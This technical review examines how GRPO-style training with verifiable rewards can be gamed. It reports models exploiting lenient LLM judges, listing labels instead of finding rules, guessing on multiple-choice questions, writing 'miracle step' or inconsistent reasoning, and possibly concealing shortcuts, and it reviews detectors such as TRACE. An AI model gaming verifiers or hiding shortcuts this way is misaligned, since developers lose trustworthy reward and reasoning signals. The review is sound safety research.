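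With the original judge, the three runs that ended with the shortest answers were the three that collapsed. With the fine-tuned judge, runs with similarly short answers had few false positives, and one ended with empty answers that seldom passed. GRPO can't easily repair such a policy, because a group of empty answers that all fail gives no reward signal. A sharp fall in length can therefore mean that the policy has stopped working, but it doesn't show that the policy is exploiting the verifier.

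Answer length also varies for ordinary reasons. *Margin-Guided Token Credit for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trained a small model with standard GRPO several times, changing only the data seed, and the average answer ranged from 652 to 2,264 tokens. The two runs with the shortest answers improved most when the paper's own method replaced GRPO, which suggests that short answers had lowered their accuracy somewhat. A fixed alarm for average lengths below 700 tokens would have flagged one of those runs and missed the other, which averaged 831 tokens. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that GRPO's division by answer length can also shorten answers as accuracy rises.

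Other exploits involve long answers. Su's model wrote more as it learned to pass the judge, and General-Verifier accepted solutions that had run on until they were cut off. Growth in length is therefore not always a good sign. In the GRPO training that the *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025) describes, though, longer answers went with higher accuracy on competition mathematics, while the reward was only weakly related to accuracy. But the developers had built some of that growth into the reward, which encouraged the model to think for longer when its answer was wrong.

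Answer length is more informative alongside other measurements. If length falls suddenly while the reward rises and the KL divergence surges, as in the opener collapse, there is strong reason to read some of the answers. Reading ten would have been enough in that case, because nearly all of them were the same two words. Su's case would have been harder to spot by reading, because the answers looked thorough, and only a comparison with the reference answers revealed the problem.

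### How much a few runs can show

A single run can prove that a failure is possible, but it gives almost no evidence of how often the failure happens or which part of the set-up caused it. For example, one run is enough to show that a judge passed "Thought Process:" thousands of times, particularly when the same judge passes that phrase in separate tests.

The opener collapse and the detailed record of the geometry problem each come from a single run, and Su's exploit appeared in one run per setup. Su later switched to a judge with a much shorter prompt and saw no more hacking in many further runs. But Su never repeated the original configuration with new seeds, so the exploit might not have returned even with the old judge.

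The best evidence on how often training collapses comes from Li and colleagues, who ran only ten seeds per condition. Five collapses in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters. The rate also applies only to a very small policy, one judge, groups of four and a threshold the experimenters chose.

These cases may be less typical than they look, because developers rarely publish an account of a run in which nothing went wrong. Zhao and colleagues began their study because a run had failed strangely, and Su wrote up an anomaly in a larger project. Nobody can therefore work out a general rate of hacking from published cases. Gupta and Joshi warn that several central results in this field rest on a single seed or a single pairing of policy and judge. They also count 44 studies that used a Qwen model among the 46 in their survey that trained a policy.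 All the policies that hacked a judge in the cases above were Qwen models too, so it is hard to tell whether Qwen is unusually prone to these exploits or appears in these cases because most studies use it.

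## Correct answers reached without sound reasoning

An exact check of the final answer avoids the judges' mistake of passing empty responses or persuasive formatting, but it can't show whether the model worked the answer out. The reasoning before a correct answer may be missing or wrong, or the model may have written it to justify an answer it had already settled on. Researchers disagree about whether training on pass-or-fail rewards makes correct answers without sound reasoning rarer or more common. The effect depends largely on how easily a model can be right by accident.

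### Listing labels instead of finding a rule

*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which the answer itself shows when reasoning is missing. A model reads a description of trains and their cars, with each train labelled eastbound or westbound. It must write a minimal logical rule that separates the two groups, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". The usual check applies the rule to the same trains and compares the resulting labels with the originals. A response that only lists train0 as eastbound and train1 as westbound passes with every label correct, although it contains no rule.

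To detect this, Helff and colleagues run each response on the original task and on a copy in which every train and car has a new name but the same colour and other attributes. A real rule about red cars still works on the copy, but a list of names fails because train0 no longer exists. A response counts as a shortcut if it passes the original task and fails the renamed one. The test needs no access to the model's weights or reasoning, but it only catches lists that use names. A response that described every eastbound train in full, with "or" between the descriptions, would still pass the renamed task and might generalise no better.

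Each model had one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks, 250 at each of four levels of difficulty:

| Model | Shortcuts in 1,000 tasks | Hardest tasks: rule found | Hardest tasks: shortcut |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 4 | 50% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5 mini, high effort | 83 | 44% | 24% |
| GPT-5 mini, medium effort | 32 | 23% | 7% |
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 0 | 8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 368 | 3% | 74% |
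| OLMo-3.1 32B | 13 | 2% | 3% |
| OLMo-3 32B | 0 | 2% | 0% |
| OLMo-3 7B | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Eight models without RLVR | 0 | 0% to 14% | 0% |

If only the labels were checked, GPT-5 nano would appear to have solved about 77% of the hardest tasks, though it had found a rule for only 3%. GPT-5 nano produced nearly three-quarters of all the shortcuts, so the overall rise in shortcuts with difficulty depends heavily on its results, although GPT-5 mini shows the same pattern. Letting GPT-5 mini think for longer raised its number of shortcuts from 0 to 83, but also raised the share of the hardest tasks it actually solved from 8% to 44%.

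GPT-5 presented one of its lists as a rule, under which a train is eastbound if it has one of several named cars. Helff and colleagues suggest that training may have created pressure to conceal the exploit. The prompt required a rule, though, so the model may only have been following the format.

Helff and colleagues also conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, but the survey of models supports this only weakly. They had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three OLMo models took no shortcuts despite being trained with RLVR. OLMo-3.1 32B, which had a longer version of the same training as OLMo-3 32B, took 13 shortcuts. This result is suggestive, but the number is small.

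Their training experiment is better evidence. They trained two copies of a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model on these tasks for about 500 steps, differing only in the check that supplied the reward. With the label check, scores on the original and renamed tasks rose together until about step 250. The score on the original tasks then kept climbing while the score on the renamed tasks levelled off, and the gap reached about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renamed-task check, the gap stayed near zero. Each check was used in only one run, but the difference is large and appears where the theory predicts it.

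### How often guesswork passes

A rule is long enough for a program to test in a second way. A single letter or number gives a checker nothing else to test, and on a multiple-choice question the model can pick the right letter for a bad reason. Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, call this a spurious reward and write its probability as

P(spurious reward) = P(unsound reasoning) · [ (1 − λ) s + λ/n ]

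The expression in brackets is the chance of choosing the right option when the reasoning is unsound. Here n is the number of options, and λ is the weight given to pure guessing, which succeeds one time in n. The remaining weight goes to s, the chance that the model prefers the right option despite its faulty reasoning, perhaps because the other options look absurd.

Suppose λ is 0.5 and s is 0.6. With four options, unsound reasoning passes 42.5% of the time. Ten options would lower this only to 35%, because the number of options affects just the guessing term. If there are still four options but the wrong ones are tempting enough to reduce s to 0.2, the pass rate falls to 22.5%. Guo, Ge and colleagues did not measure λ and s separately, so the formula explains why both the number and the quality of wrong options should matter, but does not predict how much.

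To vary the number, they took ten-option questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of academic knowledge and reasoning, and removed wrong options at random. They then trained two models on each version, using GRPO with RLOO's way of calculating advantages, and tested them on every version. Some of the accuracies were:

| Options in training | Llama-3.1-8B, two-option test | Llama-3.1-8B, ten-option test | Qwen2-7B, two-option test | Qwen2-7B, ten-option test |
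| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 80.3% | 52.4% | 77.6% | 46.7% |
| 6 | 79.6% | 57.9% | 71.2% | 49.7% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 58.6% | 68.7% | 50.1% |

Models usually did best when the test had as many options as the training questions. Training on two options made a model better at choosing between two and worse at finding the answer among ten. The model therefore probably learned, partly, to compare the options it was given. More options in training did not raise accuracy on every test.

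Models also scored clearly lower when trained with wrong options they rarely chose, while the ones they chose most often were barely better than random ones. Guo, Ge and colleagues cut the questions down to two options, selecting the wrong one by how often the model itself chose it. On the ten-option test, Qwen2-7B scored 39.9% after training with the wrong options it chose least often, 46.7% with random ones and 47.0% with those it chose most often. For Llama-3.1-8B, the scores were 49.4%, 52.4% and 53.2%.

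With the weakest options, the models also wrote shorter responses, and the share of questions on which all eight rollouts were correct rose quickly. The harm may have come from training rewarding unsound reasoning or from it running out of groups with both passes and fails, but the experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

A direct count of spurious rewards supports the idea that the answer options affect them. DeepSeek-V3.1 graded the reasoning behind each response as correct or incorrect, and people checked its grades. Increasing the number of options from two to ten cut the rate of spurious rewards from 24.1% to 9.5%. On medical questions, rewriting the wrong options over several rounds to make them more tempting cut the rate from 26.0% to 11.0%. Although this removed more than half of the spurious rewards, average accuracy on five medical tests was only about two points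 higher than after training on the original questions.

### The argument that answer rewards favour sound reasoning

The key assumption in a theorem by Wen and colleagues is that sound reasoning has a higher pass rate (α) than unsound reasoning (β). Under this assumption, GRPO favours sound reasoning, so a reward that only checks answers would improve the reasoning too.

Models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) beat their untrained versions on a single attempt, but the untrained versions often catch up when given many attempts. This comparison uses pass@K, the chance that at least one of K attempts gives the right answer. Some researchers had concluded that RLVR only makes existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues suspected that many of the untrained models' successes were accidents, so they counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct.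 An eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model checked each solution several times.

One study compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version that other researchers had trained using DAPO. On the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the trained model stayed ahead for every K up to 1,024. The effect was less apparent on two easier benchmarks and absent on Minerva, which contains many physics problems. The 2025 result is the most convincing because the organisers released those problems after the cutoff for the model's original training data.

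Wen and colleagues also repeated the DAPO training themselves and found that the share of correct answers with correct reasoning rose from the earliest steps onward. After 180 steps, most pass rates on the easier training questions were close to 100%, but a substantial fraction of the responses still contained flawed reasoning. When every response to a question passes, they all receive the same reward, so training can no longer favour the ones with sound reasoning.

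The theorem's assumption that α exceeds β is also weaker than it looks. It holds nearly by definition, because Wen and colleagues count reasoning as correct only if it is accurate and complete, and such reasoning almost always ends in the right answer. But a model can't simply decide to reason correctly, since its attempt to work through a problem may go wrong.

Suppose half of a model's answers to a multiple-choice question are bare guesses, which pass 40% of the time, and the other half are attempts at a worked solution. A fifth of the attempts are sound and pass. The rest are unsound and pass 15% of the time. Attempts pass 32% of the time overall, and the average for all answers is 36%. In a large group, sound solutions get an average advantage of about +1.33, as the theorem predicts. Unsound attempts average about −0.44, and there are four times as many of them. The text that all attempts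 share, such as an opening that sets up the problem, therefore averages about −0.08, while guesses average about +0.08. Training can thus teach the model to stop attempting worked solutions even though it rewards every sound one.

Wen and colleagues acknowledge a related exception. If a model has a bias from its original training that is wrong but happens to produce right answers, GRPO would reinforce that bias.

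### Accuracy gains without better reasoning

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, asked whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning that it writes. They cut the reasoning off after k tokens, make the model answer immediately, and record the probability pₖ that it gives to its eventual answer. With T tokens of reasoning in all, the causal importance of reasoning is

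CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same. Here it compares the chance of giving that answer after k tokens with the chance after all T tokens. A CIR near zero means the model was about as likely to give its answer before the reasoning as after it. A second measure, sufficiency, tests whether the reasoning is complete enough for a reader. A program first removes the answer from the reasoning, and GPT-4o mini then tries to recover it, once with the question and once without. The reasoning counts as sufficient if the two results agree.

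Qwen2.5-3B was trained with GRPO separately on 40 kinds of puzzle and calculation. CIR fell on 19 of them and sufficiency on 17. CIR ended below 0.1 on 18 tasks. In a run with Llama-3.2-3B on futoshiki, a number puzzle, the reasoning shrank to the words "reasoning process here", which the model had copied from the prompt's instructions.

The models apparently did not need to reason on many of these tasks. Yu and colleagues trained further copies to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these copies were about five percentage points more accurate on average than those that reasoned first. On the other tasks, the copies that reasoned first were about 18 points more accurate.

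This is consistent with the theorem, which predicts no preference for sound reasoning when responses without it pass just as often. Yu and colleagues found the opposite effect on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark, where accuracy rose from 11% to 56%, CIR from 0.23 to 0.51 and sufficiency from 0.23 to 0.42. Among the 40 tasks, CIR and sufficiency improved reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. Answer rewards thus seem to improve written reasoning mainly when the model needs it to reach the answer. A fall in CIR alone does not show reward hacking if the developer wanted only correct answers.

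Reasoning that contradicts the answer is a more serious fault. Jia, Zhang and Jiang (2026), in *Prioritizing the Best*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes images as well as text, using GRPO with a reward for the final answer. In one of their examples, the model derives −11 and then puts 10 in the answer box. A judge model checked whether the answer in each response followed from the reasoning.

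During training, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose from 49.0% to 53.6%. When Jia and colleagues counted only correct answers that were consistent with the model's reasoning, the score only rose from 47.3% to 47.4%. Correct but inconsistent answers therefore grew from 1.7% to 6.2% of all responses, accounting for almost all of the gain in accuracy. The stricter score peaked at about 51% between steps 20 and 30 and then declined while ordinary accuracy kept improving, so a developer tracking only accuracy would have had no reason to stop training.

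That decline counts against a broad reading of the theorem, under which sound reasoning should keep becoming more common. But the theorem applies only to the training questions, and the decline was measured on separate benchmarks. Consistency is also different from soundness, since a faulty derivation can lead consistently to the boxed answer, and a model can miscopy the result of a sound one.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how flawed mathematics can produce correct answers. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with PPO and a reward for the final answer, then had people read its solutions. The 131 flaws they classified included 34 cases of ignored conditions, such as dividing by a quantity without checking that it was not zero. Other flaws included generalising from a few examples and cancelling the sixes in 16/64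 to get 1/4. In 21 cases, which they called miracle steps, the correct result appeared abruptly after work that did not lead to it.

The model might have known those answers already. To test this, Mang and colleagues made it give only a final answer and collected its 64 likeliest candidates. The right answer was among them for 83% of the problems where the model's solution had miracle steps, compared with 63% where it had other flaws. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 blind guesses would cover about 6% of them. Mang and colleagues think the model had probably memorised some of the answers, but they call the evidence correlational. The model could also have used features of the question to narrow the range of possible answers.

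Given 1,024 attempts at each AIME 2024 problem, the trained model found the right answer to about 58% of the problems, but it solved only 26.7% with reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted. Rewarding correct answers can therefore leave much unsound reasoning in place. It is unclear whether the reward caused that reasoning, because the main comparison was with a model trained on a different reward, and the untrained model may have been worse. The standard was also strict, since 15 of the 131 flaws were errors that did not affect the answer.

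Larger models made similar mistakes on 32 problems that Mang and colleagues selected because their own model had used flawed reasoning every time it answered them correctly. They found flawed reasoning in 4 of 29 solutions from GPT-5, 8 of 27 from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 11 of 26 from Claude Sonnet 4 and 12 of 25 from o4-mini. Because of how they chose the problems, these proportions are weak evidence of how often the models reason badly in general.

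### Where the assumption is weakest

The bracketed expression in the multiple-choice formula is β in the theorem, the pass rate of unsound reasoning. A small set of possible answers raises β, which weakens the training signal for sound reasoning. Suppose a fifth of a model's answers rest on sound reasoning and all of those pass. If unsound reasoning passes 5% of the time, as it might when the answer is a number, each sound answer gets an average advantage of 1.78 in a large group. If it passes half the time, as in the coin-toss example, the advantage falls to 0.82. If the model can pass 70% of the time by always giving the most common label, the advantage is 0.56.

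When a question has few possible answers, training still favors sound reasoning, but less strongly. Most passing answers then lack sound reasoning, and attempts to reason that often fail can easily pass less often than guesses. Wang, Joshi and colleagues observed that models relied less on their written reasoning when trained on multiple-choice questions and on knights-and-knaves logic puzzles, which also have few possible answers.

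A model can reach correct answers without sound reasoning even when there are many possible answers. An AIME answer is very hard to guess, but a model that has memorized it can pass with any reasoning. How often a model is right without working out the answer depends on its earlier training as well as on the format of the question.

### Detecting answers that do not depend on the reasoning

People and models that check written reasoning can miss a shortcut that the reasoning doesn't mention. Wang, Joshi and colleagues therefore developed TRACE, which measures how early in its reasoning a model could have passed. TRACE cuts the reasoning off at several points, makes the model answer at each one, and estimates the average reward there. For mathematics, it samples five answers per point. The TRACE score is the area under the curve of average reward against the share of the reasoning completed.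 A model that copies a leaked answer can pass from the start, so it scores higher than a model that has to work out the answer and passes only near the end. Scores above the model's average before reinforcement learning are treated as suspicious.

They tested TRACE on Qwen2.5 models trained with RLOO (GRPO gave the same trend) in tasks with planted loopholes. The loopholes included the two faulty checkers described earlier, which accepted negative numbers or the word "else", and prompts that leaked the solution. The leaked mathematics prompts gave the correct answer as the problem's ID number. They measured detection by F1, which combines the share of flagged responses that are hacks with the share of hacks that are flagged, and is 1 for a perfect detector. For Qwen2.5-3B with leaked mathematics answers, TRACE came close to 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning levelled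 off near 0.7. With leaked programming solutions, TRACE reached about 0.6, while a 32-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning stayed below 0.1.

TRACE can't be used when a model has stopped writing any reasoning, as one did under the "else" loophole. It also flags a model that keeps writing after finding the answer without using the loophole, and it is less sensitive if the model was already exploiting the loophole before training. Yu and colleagues note that their CIR measure is similar to TRACE. Their results point to a more basic limit, because an early pass on a task the model can solve without reasoning may show only that the written reasoning was unnecessary. TRACE therefore needs a separate test of whether the model still succeeds when the suspected loophole is removed.

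TRACE also needs a reward for every early answer, which means running the verifier many times. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) avoid this in *When Confidence Rises Too Early* by measuring how soon the model commits to an answer, right or wrong. After each step of reasoning, they prompt for the answer and calculate the entropy of the model's probabilities for what comes next. Low entropy means the model has concentrated its probability on a few continuations. If entropy is low from the beginning, the model has probably chosen its answer before working through the problem.

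They compared the two methods on mathematics and on predicting what programs do. In the open-hint setting, the prompt said that a Stanford professor thought the answer was a certain value, which was the correct one. In the hidden-hint setting, the models had trained with GRPO on prompts that contained the answer without comment. In the faulty-checker setting, they had trained with a verifier that also accepted any multiple of five in mathematics, or any answer containing a "2" in the programming task. The F1 scores for Qwen2.5-3B were:

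| Task and shortcut | GPT-4o reading the reasoning | TRACE | Early commitment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mathematics, open hint | 0.641 | 0.658 | 0.732 |
| Mathematics, hidden hint | 0.622 | 0.902 | 0.904 |
| Mathematics, faulty checker | 0.602 | 0.908 | 0.906 |
| Programs, open hint | 0.627 | 0.626 | 0.633 |
| Programs, hidden hint | 0.384 | 0.658 | 0.748 |
| Programs, faulty checker | 0.522 | 0.738 | 0.796 |

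The two methods were nearly equal on mathematics when training had taught the shortcut, and early commitment did better on programs. Its clearest advantage was speed, at 0.35 seconds per mathematics response compared with 3.82 for TRACE. Neither method improved much on GPT-4o when the program prompts contained an open hint. Like an early pass, early confidence is ambiguous, since the question may just be easy.

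Wang, Pham and colleagues introduced gradient fingerprints in their work on finite-answer-space loopholes. The method uses the gradients that training on the reasoning would produce. Responses that rely on the same shortcut may have similar gradients even if their wording differs, so a detector can look for that similarity without forcing the model to answer early. The detector needs access to the weights, so outsiders cannot use it on closed models, and Zhang and colleagues object that gradient-based methods often require a lot of computation. For lucky guesses, any mistakes by the language model that judged the reasoning would also affect the detector's measured accuracy.

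## What comparing answers within a group cancels and what it amplifies

GRPO compares each rollout's reward with the others in its group, so a verifier's mistake affects training only if it changes that comparison. A mistake that raises every reward equally has no effect. Random mistakes weaken the signal, and they reverse it only if wrong answers pass more often than correct ones. A mistake that favours one or two rollouts can influence training as much as a correct solution.

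### Offsets that the whole group shares

If a verifier adds the same amount c to every score in a group, the mean rises by c and the standard deviation stays the same, so no advantage changes:

((rᵢ + c) − (mean + c)) / std = (rᵢ − mean) / std

A judge can therefore be too generous on one question and too strict on the next without distorting training, as long as it treats all answers to the same question alike. Points that every answer earns also cancel. Suppose a correct answer earns 0.8 and the right format earns 0.2. If all eight rollouts use the format, they score either 1.0 or 0.2, and GRPO computes the same advantages as it would if correct answers scored 1 and incorrect ones scored 0.

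The format points stop cancelling as soon as one rollout's format differs. If all eight answers are wrong and only one uses the format, that one scores 0.2 and the rest score 0. The mean is 0.025 and the standard deviation is about 0.066, so the formatted answer gets an advantage of 2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation makes this as large as the advantage a lone correct solution would get. Dr. GRPO, which leaves out that division, would give the formatted answer an advantage of 0.175.

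A pass-or-fail verifier can't add a fraction of a point to each answer. A lenient one passes some wrong answers and fails others, so comparing answers within a group cancels its leniency only on average.

### How random errors shrink the signal

As before, let a be the share of wrong answers that pass and b the share of correct answers that fail. Random errors multiply the correct signal by

J = 1 − a − b

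Statisticians call this Youden's index. (It is unrelated to the expected reward in the policy gradient, which also goes by J.)

If a share p of the answers is correct, the average mark is q = a + Jp. On average, correct answers score J(1 − p) above this and wrong ones score Jp below it. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of the marks, √(q(1 − q)), which the errors also change. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected gradient shrinks to J times its error-free size under Dr. GRPO, and to J · √(p(1 − p)) / √(q(1 − q)) times that size under GRPO.

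Suppose a quarter of the answers are correct, 20% of wrong answers pass and 10% of correct ones fail. J, the pass rate of correct answers minus that of wrong ones, is then 0.7. In a large group, correct answers get an average advantage of 1.08, compared with 1.73 under an error-free checker, and wrong answers get −0.36, compared with −0.58. The gap between them shrinks to 63% of its error-free size but still favors correct answers.

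Correct answers lose more of their advantage when they are rare. If only 2% of answers are correct and the verifier makes the same errors, the average advantage of a correct answer falls from 7.0 to 1.67, or 24% of its value without those errors. About 92% of the passing answers are then wrong. Training can still make progress because the false passes are spread randomly among wrong answers, while correct answers still pass more often than wrong ones.

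The cancellation also makes an obvious correction ineffective. A developer who knows a and b could replace each mark r with (r − a)/J, which equals the true reward on average, but this only shifts and rescales the marks, and GRPO removes both changes. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore corrected the divisor as well. When they trained Qwen3-0.6B on GSM8K with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1, it reached 75.7% without correction, 75.4% with the rescaled marks and 77.9% with the corrected divisor. With error-free marks, it reached 78.4%.

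### What J predicts

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive how the share of wrong answers, w, changes when GRPO trains a simple policy that can give one right and one wrong answer:

dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · [w(1 − w)]²

Here η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the marks. Every other factor is positive, so the direction of change depends on the sign of J. If J is positive, wrong answers disappear. If J is zero, for example when right and wrong answers each pass half the time, the marks carry no information about correctness and there is no systematic change. If J is negative, wrong answers pass more often than right ones and eventually replace them.

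As long as J is positive, random errors should affect how fast the policy learns but not the final outcome. Training with a verifier that has J = 0.5 should take roughly twice as many steps as training with a perfect one. This requires the policy to already produce some correct answers, since the equation gives no change when w is 1.

Rad and colleagues tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They flipped the marks at random, used groups of eight and no KL penalty, and ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps. The model solved about 12.8% of the held-out problems before training.

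| J | Wrong answers that pass | Correct answers that fail | Accuracy after training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The direction of change matches the sign of J in every row. The runs support the claim about the speed of change, but they were too short to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up, so the claim about the final outcome remains untested.

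At J = −0.1, the model lost almost all its ability. This collapse is faster than expected from the equation, because a J that close to zero should change accuracy slowly. Rad and colleagues suggest that answers may have grown past the length limit and automatically scored zero, which would have lowered J further.

False positives also did more damage than false negatives at J = 0.3. Rad and colleagues connect this to their prediction about late training, but they predict that wrong answers disappear faster when the verifier never fails a correct one, which would make false negatives more damaging. The training signal early on explains the result better. At 12.8% accuracy in a large group, the gap between the average advantages of correct and wrong answers, J/σ, is 1.56 with only false negatives and 0.68 with only false positives. The difference is smaller in groups of eight because false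 negatives leave more groups with no passes. Even so, if every problem were equally hard, the signal would be about a quarter stronger with only false negatives.

### Tests that qualify the prediction

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) flipped every mark on a random share of the questions. Gupta and Joshi report that Qwen2.5-7B improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500 with 40% of the questions flipped, and reached 75.9% with none flipped. It learned nothing at 50%, where J is zero. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning. These runs used PPO, so they test the effect of J more than the effect of comparing answers within a group.

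Under GRPO, flipping all the marks in a group reverses every advantage in it, but this may do less harm than flipping individual marks. Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye's *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, which Gupta and Joshi also review, found that flipping every mark in up to 15% of groups kept the best validation reward within two points of the clean run, while flipping 10% of individual marks lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points. A likely reason is how each kind of flip affects groups in which every answer fails. Flipping all the marks in such a group leaves them equal, so the group still gives no signal. If each mark instead flips with a probability of 10%, there is a 57% chance that at least one of eight wrong answers passes, and GRPO then reinforces it strongly.

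El Mansouri and colleagues found much larger losses in some models. They trained these with Dr. GRPO on randomly flipped marks:

| Model and benchmark | No errors | J = 0.7 | J = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM8K | 74.3% | 69.4% | 62.2% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, GSM8K | 65.7% | 59.8% | 50.2% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, MATH | 48.9% | 39.7% | 34.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH | 52.8% | 51.0% | 52.6% |
| Qwen3-4B, MATH | 52.2% | 39.5% | 24.9% |

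At J = 0.3, one model lost 0.2 points of accuracy and another lost 27, so J does not determine how much a model loses in a given amount of training.

These runs included a KL penalty, and El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors then both slow training and lower the accuracy at which it settles. In their idealised analysis, the odds of a correct answer settle at the reference model's odds multiplied by exp(J/(βσ)), where β is the strength of the penalty. With a very strong penalty of β = 1 and a reference model that is right 20% of the time, accuracy settles at 68% with a perfect verifier and about 51% with a = 0.2 and b = 0.1. At β = 0.04, the value in *DeepSeekMath*, both figures are practically 100%. With a penalty of ordinary strength, errors should therefore lower the final accuracy very little, and the losses in the table probably come more from the fixed length of training.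 Gupta and Joshi also note that the runs lacked clipping, and that restoring it in a short test raised accuracy with noisy marks by about six points.

### Why a positive J does not rule out hacking

The equation assumes that all wrong answers are equally likely to pass. A trigger breaks that assumption, so J can stay above zero while the share of sound answers falls. In the earlier example with three possible answers, 2% of answers were sound and 10% carried a trigger that always passed. About 10% of wrong answers pass at the start, so J is 0.9. As the trigger spreads, J falls towards zero but never below it, because sound answers always pass too. The share of sound answers still falls from 2% to about 1.3%. Egashira and colleagues' "python" runs also ended in collapse, although their verifier never failed a correct answer and J could therefore never have been negative.

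Wrong answer keys can do similar damage if they contain mistakes the model tends to make. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) used a model's own mistakes as the answer key. When every answer in the key was wrong, the trained model did about as well as the untrained one on its first attempt at MATH-500 problems, but fell behind when both had several attempts. On two sets of competition problems, the untrained model was ahead at almost any number of attempts. Rewarding format alone gave better results than using the wrong key.

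Gupta and Joshi report that the average drop in score on five mathematics benchmarks grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the answer key was wrong to 9.8 points when all of it was wrong. They also report that 16.4% of one set of supposedly wrong labels were actually right. Counting correct labels as wrong can make training look more tolerant of errors than it is.

### One trigger in a group of eight

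Suppose one rollout in eight contains a trigger and passes, while the other seven fail. GRPO gives the triggered answer an advantage of 2.65, compared with 0.875 without dividing by the standard deviation. This comparison overstates the effect of the division, because a higher learning rate could make up for a constant factor of three. But the division also changes how much groups count relative to each other, which a learning rate can't undo. If a group's weight is the sum of its positive advantages, a group with one pass in eight has 66% of the weight of a group with four passes under GRPO, and 44% without the division. In groups of 64, a group with one pass has 25% of the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO, and only 6% without the division.

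Dividing by the standard deviation therefore amplifies all rare passes. This helps the model learn from its occasional correct answers on difficult problems, but it gives the same boost to false positives, which are the only passes possible on problems the model can't solve. Whether the amplification is useful depends on which kind of rare pass is more common on hard problems.

### When every answer carries the trigger

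If all eight rollouts carry the trigger, all eight pass and every advantage is zero, so training no longer reinforces the trigger or teaches the task. If one rollout instead solves the task correctly without the trigger, it also passes, and every advantage is still zero. If one rollout instead gives a wrong answer without the trigger, it alone fails and gets an advantage of −2.65, while the other seven each get 0.38.

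The few groups that still give a signal therefore mostly reinforce the habit. If 99% of rollouts contain the trigger and pass, and the rest fail, about 8% of groups contain a failure, and each of these pushes the policy back towards the trigger. Egashira and colleagues' near-miss runs stalled in much the same way once nearly every wrong answer passed.

A KL penalty still pulls the policy back towards the reference model when the advantages are zero. But if this makes the trigger less common, more answers fail, and GRPO starts rewarding the trigger again.

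*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a case where this saturation was complete. Qwen2.5-3B was trained on science questions with no answer key, and an answer earned 1 if it matched the most common answer in its group. By step 846, the model gave 0 as the final answer to unrelated problems. In one rollout, it correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. Every rollout gave the same answer, so all of them earned full reward, and the reward could not distinguish the model's sound working from its useless answer.

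### How one false pass changes the other advantages

A false pass does harm by reinforcing a bad answer and by changing the baseline for the rest of the group. Suppose a group contains one sound solution and seven failures. The solution gets an advantage of 2.65 and each failure gets −0.38. If a trigger makes one of the failures pass, the solution's advantage drops to 1.73, and the six remaining failures get −0.58 each.

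Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, argue that a developer can't repair this by reducing the suspicious answer's advantage afterwards. They consider a group in which one answer has an unsupported reward and the others score zero. Suppose the developer gives that answer a reliability of 0.01 and the others 1. In a group of eight, the three ways of using this number have different effects:

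| How the trainer uses the reliability | Suspicious answer | Each other answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplies the finished advantage | 0.026 | −0.38 |
| Weights the mean and standard deviation too | 0.26 | −0.04 |
| STAR-GRPO | at most 0.01 | at most 0.0014 in size |

Multiplying each answer's finished advantage by its reliability nearly removes the suspicious answer's advantage, but leaves the full penalty on the seven others, whose advantages would have been zero without the false reward. Weighting the mean and standard deviation by reliability reduces that penalty, but the smaller standard deviation then increases the suspicious answer's advantage again. STAR-GRPO uses the reliabilities to estimate the baseline, limits the influence of extreme scores, and scales down the whole update when a group's rewards look unreliable.

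Tian and colleagues obtain the reliability by scoring each answer twice, for example with the training judge and with a second judge that does not see the marking criteria. They prove that a detector with only one score can't, in general, distinguish an inflated reward from an earned one, and that two scores don't help if the exploit raises both equally. In a test on medical reasoning, STAR-GRPO raised the score given by a third judge, which was not used in training, from 0.271 to 0.317. The gap between the training score and that judge's score narrowed from 0.294 to 0.232, so much of the disagreement remained.

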